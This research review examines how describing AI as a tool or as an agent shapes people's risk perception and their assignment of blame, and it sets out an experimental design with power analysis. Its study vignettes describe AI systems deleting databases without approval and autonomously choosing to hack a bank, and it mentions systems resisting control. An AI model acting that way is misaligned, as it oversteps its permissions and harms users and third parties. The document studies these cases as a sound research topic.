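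Berent's own view is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's. She thinks a robot rebellion is unlikely, but that AI endangers privacy, security and democracy, and she wants governments to regulate it aggressively. Andreessen accepts that criminals will use AI, but thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with them.

The four combinations are not equally common. Field's survey found that experts who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But Andreessen agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a tool and disagrees with them about how dangerous it is. LeCun and Bostrom both expect machines with goals, and they also disagree about the danger. Both disputes are about whether people will control the technology well, so calling it something else would not resolve them.

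### A tool for making life easier

Assuming that a tool is good to have may matter more than assuming that it is passive. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, reports that Americans generally see technology as a tool for making life easier and getting things done faster. They therefore assume its purpose is fundamentally good, which makes it harder for them to think critically about its harms. The guide also describes a rival assumption that AI is opposed to humankind and will replace people. It says the same person can hold several such assumptions, much as Lee found in his 1963 survey.

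FrameWorks tested ways of changing these views on 8,255 people. The evidence for the assumption about tools is weaker than that number suggests, because it seems to come from earlier interviews. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026), 7,867 of the participants were in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period, so many of them had probably never used a chatbot.

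In the experiments, some people read a short message and others went straight to the questions. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by about 4 and 6 percent when messages explained that people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results. Calling AI an amplifier of society's biases lowered the belief that AI is unbiased by 4 percent. Describing AI as an "echo" of those biases had little effect by itself (1.75 percent). When the message added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, belief that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5 percent.

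To address the fear that AI will take over, the FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it is not aware or conscious as humans are. This is close to describing AI as a tool. In focus groups and interviews, some people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured by this explanation and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control.

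This is some of the most direct evidence that describing AI as a passive process lowers one kind of perceived risk, though it comes from 36 people in focus groups and 100 in interviews. In a pilot survey of 250 people, 21 percent also said a definition had changed their understanding. But everyone in the pilot answered the same questions before and after reading a definition, so there was no comparison group to show how answering twice alone would affect the answers.

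The reassurance might be unwarranted, because a system could resist control without being conscious, as Russell's coffee robot does. The FrameWorks Institute itself warns instead that the definition may make AI seem objective and free of error, so it advises campaigners to also explain how biased data affect the results.

FrameWorks wants to keep fears of an AI takeover in the background, partly so that people can focus on present harms such as discrimination. But three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, suggest that such fears do not reduce concern about present harms. According to DIZH, a digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities, participants remained highly concerned about problems such as job losses and discrimination even after reading dramatic warnings about AI. Hoes told the University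 of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Campaigners may therefore not need to play down takeover fears to raise concern about present harms.

The FrameWorks Institute's results also don't show whether any of its messages changed what people wanted governments to do. All three experiments asked about policies such as audits and limits on data collection. The graphs in the supplement show changes in beliefs about bias and human involvement but none in support for policies.

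### Pandora's box and the Terminator

Films may seem a more likely source of the idea of AI as an agent than vignettes or definitions. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether images from films matter. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults. Some read a "social progress" frame, which said AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both frames, and a fourth read neither. Participants also saw either no images or images of virtual assistants, friendly-looking robots, or the villains of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

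The images alone had no detectable effect on support for AI, which the researchers measured from 0 to 4 with questions about developing, funding and banning it. The text had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 after the progress frame and 2.41 after the Pandora's box frame, a reliable difference (d = 0.17). People who read neither averaged 2.50, which did not differ reliably from either group. Hou and colleagues' much longer articles about catastrophic risks did lower people's opinion of AI's effect on society.

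Images did affect support when combined with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about progress and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read about Pandora's box and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from the images without a matching text. But these are the most extreme of 16 groups, so the gap of about half a point probably exaggerates the true difference.

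One reason the images had so little effect may be that people already thought of these stories, such as the Terminator, when AI came up. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, respondents to a national survey brought up both progress and Pandora's box on their own when they described AI.

The experiment can't show how people would have judged AI if it had been presented as a tool, because nobody saw it presented that way. Before seeing any frame or image, every participant read a definition of AI that included the phrase "computers being able to think for themselves". Even the group that supported AI most, which read about progress and saw a photograph of a smart speaker, had read this definition first.

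## Who is blamed when AI is described as an agent?

According to the accountability argument, describing an AI system as an agent after something goes wrong helps the company behind it, because people blame the AI instead. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) describes a case that seems to fit. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave priority vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, and its leaders attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested. Some chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them". If "them" meant the leaders, these protesters blamed the algorithm without excusing the people who used it.

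Researchers can test the accountability argument by changing only how an event is described. In the case of the missing database, one group would read that the AI deleted it and another that the database disappeared during a cleanup, with the same log file behind both descriptions. If readers blame the employee less merely because "the AI" is the subject of the sentence, the wording has misled them. Researchers can also change the event itself, so that in one story an employee tells the system to delete the database and in another the system chooses it by itself. This doesn't directly test the argument, which is about wording, because readers who blame the employee less when the system made the choice are responding to a real difference between the events.

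### The same mistake in different words

Grammar can affect how people assign blame for ordinary accidents. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, cite an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a Mrs Smith who reaches for a napkin. Participants read either that "she toppled the candle" and set the tablecloth alight, or that "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth caught fire. Those who read that she toppled it blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team has since replicated the result.

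Petersen and Almor tested whether grammar has a similar effect when the accident involves an AI. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analysed the answers of the 122 who finished and could recall the story. In the story, the company Health A.I. releases a language model, Dr. A.I., which recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who follow the advice end up in hospital, and one dies. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale from 1 to 100, and said how much experience they had with AI.

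Petersen and Almor report that when the AI was described as an agent, students with little AI experience held it more responsible, and students held the company less responsible regardless of experience. They conclude that such wording can lead even people experienced with AI to blame AI companies less.

The average ratings don't show this. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agentive version, where the AI was the grammatical agent, than in the instrument version (72.1 compared with 69.3). The AI's averages were 49.9 and 49.1. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers puts the effect on the company's rating between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 11.

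Petersen and Almor note that averages are not very informative here, because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They therefore used a statistical model that predicts where on the scale a rating will fall without assuming that ratings cluster around the average. In such a model, the effect of the wording on a student with AI experience E is β₁ + β₂ log E. For the company, β₁ was negative (z = −2.01) and β₂ was positive (z = 2.42), both statistically significant because they are more than about 2 from zero. Petersen and Almor interpret this to mean that the company's responsibility fell more among more experienced students. But if a negative β₁ means a fall, a positive β₂ makes the fall smaller as experience increases.

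The results for the AI suggest another reading. They have the same signs (−1.86 and 2.13), and Petersen and Almor take them to mean that inexperienced students gave the AI more responsibility in the agentive version. If they coded the two versions the same way in both models, then inexperienced students also gave the company more responsibility in the agentive version, and only more experienced students gave it less. This would explain why the company's average was slightly higher in that version, since half the students rated their AI experience at 10 or below.

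The sample was also small, and Petersen and Almor did not calculate in advance how many people they needed. They argue that they had enough because the size of the effect on the AI's responsibility barely changed when the last 15 students were added, but adding 15 people to 122 will seldom change an estimate much, whether or not it is accurate. The two versions also differ in content as well as grammar, since only the agentive version calls the recommendation an error and only the instrument version says that Dr. A.I. relied on the company's data. Hou and colleagues, who gave people far more text to read, found no clear effect of humanlike wording on how people ranked those responsible for harm.

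### A tool or an artist

Describing an AI more fully as an agent seems to affect how people assign responsibility, but not in the way the accountability argument predicts. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine learning algorithm for $432,500 and announced that it was "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the French art collective that had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, an artist whose code Obvious appears to have reused, received nothing, and neither did the researchers who had invented the algorithm.

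*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this sale. About 320 people read about a similar artwork, which either sold at a prestigious auction house or led to a fine for breach of copyright. The text described the AI either as a tool used by a human artist or as an artist itself. People who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. By a rough conversion from the published statistics, each of these differences was between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. People who read about an AI artist also gave more to the technologist and less to the human artist when dividing the award or the fine among the humans.

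The human artist in this story is the AI's user, while the technologist is closer to its developer. So when the AI was described as an agent, people assigned less responsibility to the user and more to the developer, for both good and bad outcomes, possibly because a more capable system makes the user's contribution look smaller and the developer's look larger. But a story about an AI artist may also lead people to believe that the human did less of the work, so the result is not purely about wording.

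### Who decided to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado varied the events themselves. In every story, somebody hacks accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Participants from Britain and the United States rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses and how much each was to blame. They rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone fully or no one at all.

The first study used only the story in which the user, Henry Brown, asks for money and the AI chooses hacking. Its 50 participants blamed the AI more than Brown (78 versus 45). In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story, which differed in how much the AI decided. In the third, another 160 read stories in which Brown and the AI had swapped roles.

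| Who decided what | Person as cause | AI as cause | Blame for person | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells person to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

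When Brown set both the goal and the means, participants considered him more of a cause than the AI, even though the AI did the hacking. When the AI chose the means, they considered the AI more of a cause than Brown. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no detectable difference to either party's ratings. In that version, Brown asked the AI for nothing and only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, yet participants blamed him as much as when he had asked for money.

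Carro and Lagnado explain the reversal by autonomy. Participants see an AI that only carries out an order as a mechanism for the user's decision, so they trace the harm back to the user. An AI that chooses for itself interrupts this link between the user and the harm. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a study by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit for a task when it behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the outcome.

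The stories also differ in Brown's intentions. He is "a malicious user" in the story where he orders the hacking, but in the other he only asks for money and never mentions a crime. This may explain more of the fall in his blame, from 87 to 50, than the AI's autonomy does. The rise in the AI's blame, from 47 to 74, is harder to explain that way because the AI hacks the bank in both stories. But some of the rise could come from the wording used when the AI chooses the means, which includes "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously".

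Swapping the roles showed that participants blamed an AI less than a person for the same decision, which suggests they held it to a lower standard. A person who chose to hack the bank received 94 points of blame, and an AI that did so received 74. A person who ordered somebody else to do it received 87 points and an AI received 57, even though the story called the AI "rogue".

### Adding the developer

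A company can benefit from blame directed at its AI only if people would otherwise have blamed the company. Carro and Lagnado tested this more directly by adding the AI's developer to the stories. In stories where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In stories where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had not tested it properly.

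The developer received 78 points of blame when Brown gave the order and 82 when the AI made the choice. The difference is not statistically significant, so the AI's decision did not visibly reduce the developer's blame. The comparison is imperfect because ignoring a test result may be worse than skipping the test. The developer was also negligent in both stories, and a company that had tested its system carefully might benefit more from having an AI to blame.

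The developer's presence seemed to reduce the user's blame instead. In the stories where the AI chose hacking, blame for Brown, the user, fell from 50 without a developer to 36 with one, while the AI's fell from 74 to 68. Brown's blame fell despite a new detail that ought to have increased it: he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer reduced what participants attributed to the user but not to the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the drop in Brown's blame was not significantly larger than the drop in the AI's.

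The comparison also relies on participants from separate studies, whose average ages were 38 and 46. A fifth study, whose participants averaged 45, adds to this concern. It described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that acts. Brown's blame for a harmless request was only 28 there, although he did the same thing as in the second study. Participants may have divided the blame among more parties because the AI was split into parts, or the older participants may have been more forgiving of a careless user. They were not more forgiving in general, since they gave Brown 93 points when he ordered the hacking.

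### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In a study with preregistered hypotheses, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault in each case they judged. Each participant judged two of four cases involving a victim, an AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. One case closely resembles the missing database. A restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's electronics shop and asks it to fix his slow website. The system finds the server full, assumes that old order data no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the data belonged to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

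At first, the mock jurors could assign fault to the AI itself, and about 36 percent did so in at least one of their two cases. Jurors assigned it some fault in 37 percent of the judgements about the deleted data and 40 percent of those about a leaked manuscript, but in only 16 percent of those about a fake kidnapping and 10 percent of those about a harmful weight-loss plan. In the stories Nguyen and colleagues wrote, the deployer contributed to the harm only in the first two cases. Jurors therefore blamed the AI most often in the cases that also gave them a reason to blame the company.

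The jurors explained their answers in writing. One gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and refused to blame the company separately because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Proponents of the accountability argument warn about exactly this reasoning. Another gave the AI 35 percent, but added that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

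How much agency jurors attributed to AI hardly predicted how much fault they assigned to it (correlation 0.12, 95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25). The correlation between fault and attributed experience, such as the capacity to feel pain, was 0.11 and also uncertain. Both are far below the correlation that Gray and colleagues found between attributed agency and deserved punishment. However, Nguyen and colleagues asked the jurors about the AI systems they used in daily life, not the fictional one on trial. A juror who thinks a chatbot plans nothing may still believe that the system in the story chose which files to delete. The study suggests that a person's general view of AI predicts blame poorly, but it is weaker evidence about whether blame depends on the agency people see in a particular system.

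Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. Suppose a juror had first given the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the juror gave the AI's whole share to the company, the company would have 55 percent. If the juror instead kept the other three shares in proportion, the victim would have about 12 percent, the company 47 and the user 41.

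With the AI removed, one juror who began with those numbers assigned 25 percent of the blame to the victim, 30 percent to the company and 45 percent to the user, which lowered the company's share. Many American states deduct the victim's share from the compensation, so the deduction on a $100,000 loss would be $25,000 instead of about $12,000.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the victim or user ends up with more blame than expected. Among judgements that had blamed the AI, they found leakage in 73 percent if the company is expected to absorb the AI's whole share, but in only 27 percent if the other parties are expected to keep the same proportions of blame relative to one another. The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, which Nguyen and colleagues do not commit themselves to. The lower figure is more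 informative about whether jurors favour the company. It suggests that most jurors did not shift extra fault onto the victim or user, although a substantial minority did.

We can't tell whether having the option of blaming the AI changed how jurors saw the company, because every juror considered the AI's fault before learning that the AI could not be at fault. The survey also reminded them of their earlier answers.

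### Where the AI's blame comes from

Whether blaming the AI reduces the company's blame depends partly on how researchers ask. In Joo's first study, 180 people read about offences based on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling Black people as gorillas, and divided 100 percent of the responsibility. On average they gave programmers 40 percent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. For each point higher that people rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale, they gave the AI about 4 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

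This study is the best evidence that people who see a mind in an AI excuse the company, but any blame participants gave the AI had to be taken from someone else. The finding is also only a correlation, so people who already wanted to excuse the company may have found it easier to see a mind in its product.

Participants who rated each party separately could blame one more without blaming another less. In Carro and Lagnado's study, they gave the AI 20 more points of blame when it chose hacking for itself. They blamed the user less, but not the developer. Epstein and colleagues' participants also held the user less responsible when they read about an AI artist. So when people can blame everyone as much as they like, the AI seems to take some blame from the user and the rest adds to the total. This is less worrying for anyone who wants to hold AI companies to account, though it could matter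 a great deal when the user is itself a company, such as a hospital or bank that bought its AI system from another company.

Blame also seems to depend more on what the AI did than on the grammar of the story. The AI's blame rose by about 26 points when it chose the means instead of following an order, while Dr. A.I.'s average responsibility changed by less than one point between the two wordings. The true gap may be smaller, because the students' ratings varied too much to rule out a wording effect of roughly 13 points in either direction, and Carro and Lagnado changed some of their wording too. A company that wants to avoid blame would still probably gain more from persuading people that its system acted on its own than from making "the AI" the subject of its sentences.

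## How to study the effect of a metaphor

Results in studies of blame differed depending on whether participants divided 100 percent of the blame among the parties or rated each party separately. Research on metaphors for AI also depends on many such choices of method. A researcher starting afresh would first find out which metaphors people already have for AI, then measure how common those metaphors are in what people read, and then run an experiment to test whether a metaphor changes people's judgements.

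### Finding the pictures people hold

The simplest method is to have people complete a sentence, as Cheng and colleagues did with "AI is like ... because ...". The reason people give is often more informative than the comparison itself. One participant compared AI to teaching a dog tricks, while another compared it to a dog because a gentle dog may suddenly bite. A researcher who recorded only the noun would count these as the same answer.

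Open answers take work to clean and sort. Cheng and colleagues blocked pasting and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, though some of these may have come from people who chose a common comparison. They merged the software's 50 clusters by hand and grouped metaphors about stringing ideas together with those about a chef combining ingredients. Other researchers might have kept these apart. The shares for each metaphor would be more convincing if a second team had independently sorted the same answers into similar groups.

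An open prompt shows which comparison comes to mind first, but people may reason with a different one. Cheng and colleagues asked for a metaphor for how AI works, and that wording may favour comparisons with machines. Asking what it is like to work with AI could well bring out others.

The mental models interview gets closer to how people reason. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman describe the method in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*. Researchers first work with experts to diagram the factors that affect a risk, with arrows showing how they influence each other. They then interview members of the public and compare each person's account with the diagram, noting which links are missing, which are wrong and which the experts had not thought of. Finally, they give a questionnaire to a larger sample to estimate how common each belief is.

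One early subject was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Radon decays within days, so keeping it out solves the problem. Some people thought that all radioactive substances, including radon, contaminated a house permanently. A homeowner who believed this might see no point in testing.

For the company's cleanup system, the diagram would include the user's instruction, the system's training, its access to folders, a person's approval, the deletion and the backup. One arrow would run from the training to the choice of files, and someone who pictures the system as a hammer would probably omit that arrow. The interviewer would begin with "Tell me about this system" and ask follow-up questions only about what the interviewee mentions. By asking a question such as "Could it look for a way around a locked folder?", the interviewer would suggest the idea that the researcher is trying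 to detect.

Experts broadly agree on how radon gets into houses, but Field's survey found AI experts divided over whether future AI systems will have goals of their own. Researchers can use a single expert diagram as the standard for permissions, approvals and backups, but they would need several for goals. If a layperson's view of goals differs from any one of those diagrams, researchers should treat the difference as a disagreement, since it may not be an error.

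Neither method shows that a picture causes a judgement, but both supply material for experiments. Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with 374 people before their main experiments. One group defined autonomy in their own words, mostly as independence, freedom, decision-making and control. Another ranked the capacities they associated with it, and a third tried out draft descriptions of the AI.

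The FrameWorks Institute also describes moving from interviews and group discussions to experiments, but its dates don't fit that order. It says the interviews took place in December 2022, the discussions in August 2023, and all three experiments between July 2022 and March 2023.

### Measuring pictures in text

To find out how often people come across humanlike descriptions of AI, researchers can use AnthroScore, the automatic measure that Cheng's team later used on the metaphors. As Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, explain, the procedure is to take a sentence about a technology, hide the words that refer to it, and use a language model trained to fill gaps to calculate how probable each pronoun would be in their place. In simplified form, the score is

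A = ln [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take the sentence "___ apologized to the customer", and suppose that "he" and "she" have a combined probability of 0.40 and "it" has 0.20. The score is ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69, which means that a human pronoun is twice as probable as "it". For "___ crashed during the update", the invented probabilities might be 0.015 and 0.60. The score is then −3.69, and "it" is 40 times as probable.

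A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores, which would be −1.50 for these two. Researchers can instead report the share of sentences that score above zero (here, one half), as Cheng's team did for the metaphors. Ordinary technical writing scores far below zero (a random sample of sentences from research abstracts and news headlines averaged −3.28), so the measure is more useful for comparing bodies of text than for deciding whether a particular sentence is humanlike.

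Cheng and colleagues scored about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from 2007 to 2023 for humanlike wording. Such wording became more common over the period, and it was more common in news headlines about the papers than in the abstracts. The scores measure only the wording readers encounter, so we can't use them to determine what readers come to believe.

To validate the scores, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those that attributed feelings, actions or thoughts to the technology. The marked sentences were more likely than the others to have above-average scores. The score of a single sentence can still mislead. One of the paper's high-scoring examples states that large language models "don't actually think", so a writer could raise an article's score by arguing against humanlike language.

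A bigger problem for research on the tool picture is that AnthroScore measures human likeness rather than agency. A wasp looking for a way out of a room is pursuing a goal, but English speakers call it "it". A sentence such as "The system tried a second account when the first stopped working" might score low for the same reason, even though it describes the behaviour that worries critics of the tool picture. Conversely, Cheng and colleagues note that a model that "struggles" with a task sounds humanlike but has little agency or power.

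When Hou and colleagues edited articles for their experiment, they distinguished wording that makes the AI the agent from wording that uses a humanlike verb. "AI is producing content" makes the AI the agent but has a verb that is not especially human, while "AI is being used to craft content" has a more human verb but makes the AI an instrument. They counted both kinds of wording as humanlike and used GPT-5.4 to find them in participants' writing. In a manual check of 100 samples, 94 percent of the phrases the model flagged were correct, and it found 92 percent of the phrases a person found. Their instructions also excluded denials such as "AI does not understand language". A study of the tool picture could use the same procedure and report the two counts separately.

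### One experiment in full

If people who read articles describing AI as humanlike saw more agency in it, they might have chosen those articles because they already saw AI that way. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning which articles people read. Such an experiment can use the story of the deleted database.

Three groups of participants would read the same log, each with a different description above it. At noon, an engineer gives an AI system called Tidy write access to the company's folders and types "tidy up the files". At 2 a.m., Tidy issues a command that deletes the order database. Nobody has approved or forbidden the deletion, and the last backup is a week old.

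| Version | What the text calls Tidy | Comparison | The deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | an AI tool for clearing out servers | The company uses it as a household uses a vacuum cleaner | The company lost its order database in an overnight cleanup with Tidy |
| Agent | an AI agent for clearing out servers | The company uses it as a household uses a hired cleaner | Tidy deleted the company's order database overnight |
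| Neutral | an AI system for clearing out servers | None; a sentence of the same length says when the company bought it | The company's order database disappeared overnight |

All three versions include "AI", because some of Inie's participants took plainer wording to mean that a product was not AI. None includes "decided", "wanted" or "mistook", because the log doesn't show whether those words would be true. With the neutral version, a researcher can tell whether the tool picture reassures people, the agent picture alarms them, or both. It is also a better comparison than having a control group read nothing, as the FrameWorks Institute did, because any story about a lost database might make people more worried about AI.

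Before the experiment, a separate group would read the descriptions and answer questions about the events, such as who gave Tidy access and whether anyone had forbidden the deletion. If readers of the agent version more often believed that Tidy had disobeyed an order, the wording would have changed their understanding of the facts, and the researcher would need to rewrite it. These questions should not cover Tidy's capabilities, because the experiment is meant to measure how the wording changes beliefs about them.

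With only one story, any difference between the groups might also come from a quirk of that text. The researcher could write three versions of each of perhaps eight incidents, from a wrongly cancelled order to a leaked file, and give each participant one incident at random.

After reading, participants would answer several sets of questions in random order. One set would measure how much agency they attribute to Tidy, such as whether it planned its steps, chose between options and would try another route if someone blocked the first. Separate sets would cover whether Tidy has feelings and whether it can tell right from wrong. For perceived risk, participants would estimate how likely Tidy is to delete something important in the next month and rate how dangerous such systems are in general. The policy questions would match the story. For example, participants might give their view of a law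 that requires a person's approval before an AI system does anything irreversible, and say how urgent that law is.

Readers would finish by completing the sentence "Tidy is like ... because ...". This checks whether they took in the metaphor, and it comes last because asking earlier would draw attention to the comparison. If readers of the tool and agent versions gave similar answers, the texts would have failed to convey different pictures of Tidy, and finding no difference in perceived risk would not be evidence against the theory.

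The researcher should keep everyone in the main analysis, including people who did not take in the metaphor. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and removing people because of how they responded to the text can undo that. Even routine exclusions can affect one group more than another. In Pauketat's first experiment, 14 people who had read about the autonomous Corion failed an attention check, compared with 6 who had read about the other version. Pauketat and colleagues had planned to exclude such people, and the exclusions probably made little difference, since 254 people remained. But researchers can easily report the results with and without exclusions.

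The researcher would preregister the study by publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Comparing the tool and agent versions with the neutral one on agency, risk and policy support requires six tests. If the descriptions had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. A simple and strict remedy is to divide the 5 percent by six and require a p-value below 0.008 for each test. The plan would also specify the exclusion criteria, the sample size and the smallest effect that would matter.

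### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two averages, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The table uses the unrounded values of both.

| True effect (d) | People per group | Total for three groups |
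|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,179 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,710 |

Halving the effect quadruples the sample. The stricter threshold for six tests would raise the 393 to about 600.

The "Dr. A.I." study of agentive wording analysed 122 students, about 60 in each group. A study with groups of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.51. In Pauketat's first experiment, telling people outright that an AI acted completely independently changed perceived harm by only 0.28, so a change of grammar is unlikely to have an effect as large as 0.51.

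If the true effect were 0.2, a study with 60 people per group would detect it only about one time in five. The observed difference would have to be about 0.36 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the effect by nearly 80 percent or more. The study's main claims were about how the effect varied with the students' experience of AI. These are even harder to establish, because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole sample.

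Hou and colleagues found little effect of humanlike wording. When they combined the two technologies, they compared groups of 366 and 352 people. A comparison of groups that size can reliably detect an effect of roughly 0.21, but has only a 27 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1. For language models alone, the groups had 175 and 162 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.31 or more.

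Measuring the same attitude beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If the two measurements correlate at ρ, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 would cut 1,570 people per group to about 800. The first survey should be at least a week earlier, so that participants are less likely to remember their answers and try to be consistent.

As with safety testing, Hou and colleagues used different statements about losing control of AI before and after the reading, so the change in agreement is hard to interpret. Agreement fell in all four groups that read ordinary articles, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points on a five-point scale. The articles may have reassured people, but the second set of statements was also harder to agree with. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim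 that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off.

### Supporting a null result

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Bayes factors and equivalence tests are two ways to tell these apart.

A Bayes factor in favour of no effect, written BF₀₁, is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. Hou and colleagues treated values above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. To calculate the second probability, a researcher has to say how large the effect would be if it existed. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. For an estimated difference b with standard error s, and with z = b/s, this gives

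BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−½ z² τ² / (τ² + s²)]

Suppose the two groups differ by 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.1. If τ is 0.5, the Bayes factor is 4.5, which is moderate evidence for no effect. If τ is 0.25, it is 2.4, which is inconclusive. A difference this small is stronger evidence against an effect for someone who expected large effects than for someone who expected small ones.

Hou and colleagues set τ at one-eighth of the width of each scale, or half a point on the five-point scales. This means that, if wording matters, the chance of an effect larger than a third of a point is about 50%, which is a lot to expect from changing some verbs. When they halved τ, the number of outcomes favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems, out of 13 each. The evidence against small effects is therefore much weaker than the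 main analysis suggests. Hou and colleagues call the results "generally consistent" across these settings, and no outcome became clear evidence for an effect.

For an equivalence test, the researcher decides beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, Δ. The data rule out effects as large as Δ in either direction if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. With 360 people per group, the interval extends about 0.12 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so if Δ is 0.2 standard deviations, an estimate within about 0.08 of zero would establish equivalence. With 60 per group, the interval extends 0.30 on either side, so even an estimate of zero would not be enough. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out effects of 0.1 when the true effect is zero, a researcher would need about 1,700 people per group.

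Hou and colleagues did not run equivalence tests, but their published figures allow a rough one. Among people who read about language models, agreement with the statements about losing control fell about 0.12 points less in the group that read humanlike wording. The reported p-value of 0.122 implies a 90 percent interval from roughly 0 to 0.25 points. This rules out an effect of 0.5 points on the five-point scale, but not one of 0.2 points.

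Researchers should choose Δ based on what would matter in practice, and justify their choice before they see the data. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th. That shift would hardly matter for one manager's decision about folder access, but might matter for a close vote on a law.

### Faults that a larger sample cannot fix

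A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but the study may still be measuring something other than the metaphor's effect. In this research, the most common reason is wording that also changes the facts about the AI. For example, Corion can turn itself on in only one version of Pauketat's story, so the experiments show how people react to an AI with different abilities. They were not designed to show how a metaphor changes people's reactions to the same AI.

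The problem can also arise when a text does use a metaphor. The FrameWorks Institute compares AI to an amplifier, but its description also states outright that AI can distort the perception of reality. If readers become more worried about bias, the plain statement alone may have been enough to cause this. A researcher could check by giving another group only the statement.

Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The risk was high in the FrameWorks Institute's pilot survey because participants had to say whether a definition had changed their understanding before they answered the earlier questions again. Pauketat and colleagues reduced part of this risk by advertising a "Social Science Study" without mentioning AI. Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or put the main questions in a separate survey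 a few days later.

Measuring behaviour also helps, since people may think less about pleasing the researcher when their own money is at stake. Participants could choose which folders Tidy may open and how often it must ask for approval, and they would lose part of a bonus if it deleted the wrong file.

A third fault is in how studies test whether the agent picture makes people more afraid by increasing the agency they attribute to AI. Researchers often measure attributed agency as a mediator and multiply the effect of the picture on attributed agency (a) by the relation between attributed agency and perceived risk (b). Random assignment helps justify treating a as causal, but not b, because people who already fear AI may also see more agency in it. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the estimated effect through agency is 0.15, but if half of b comes from existing fear, the true effect is only 0.075.

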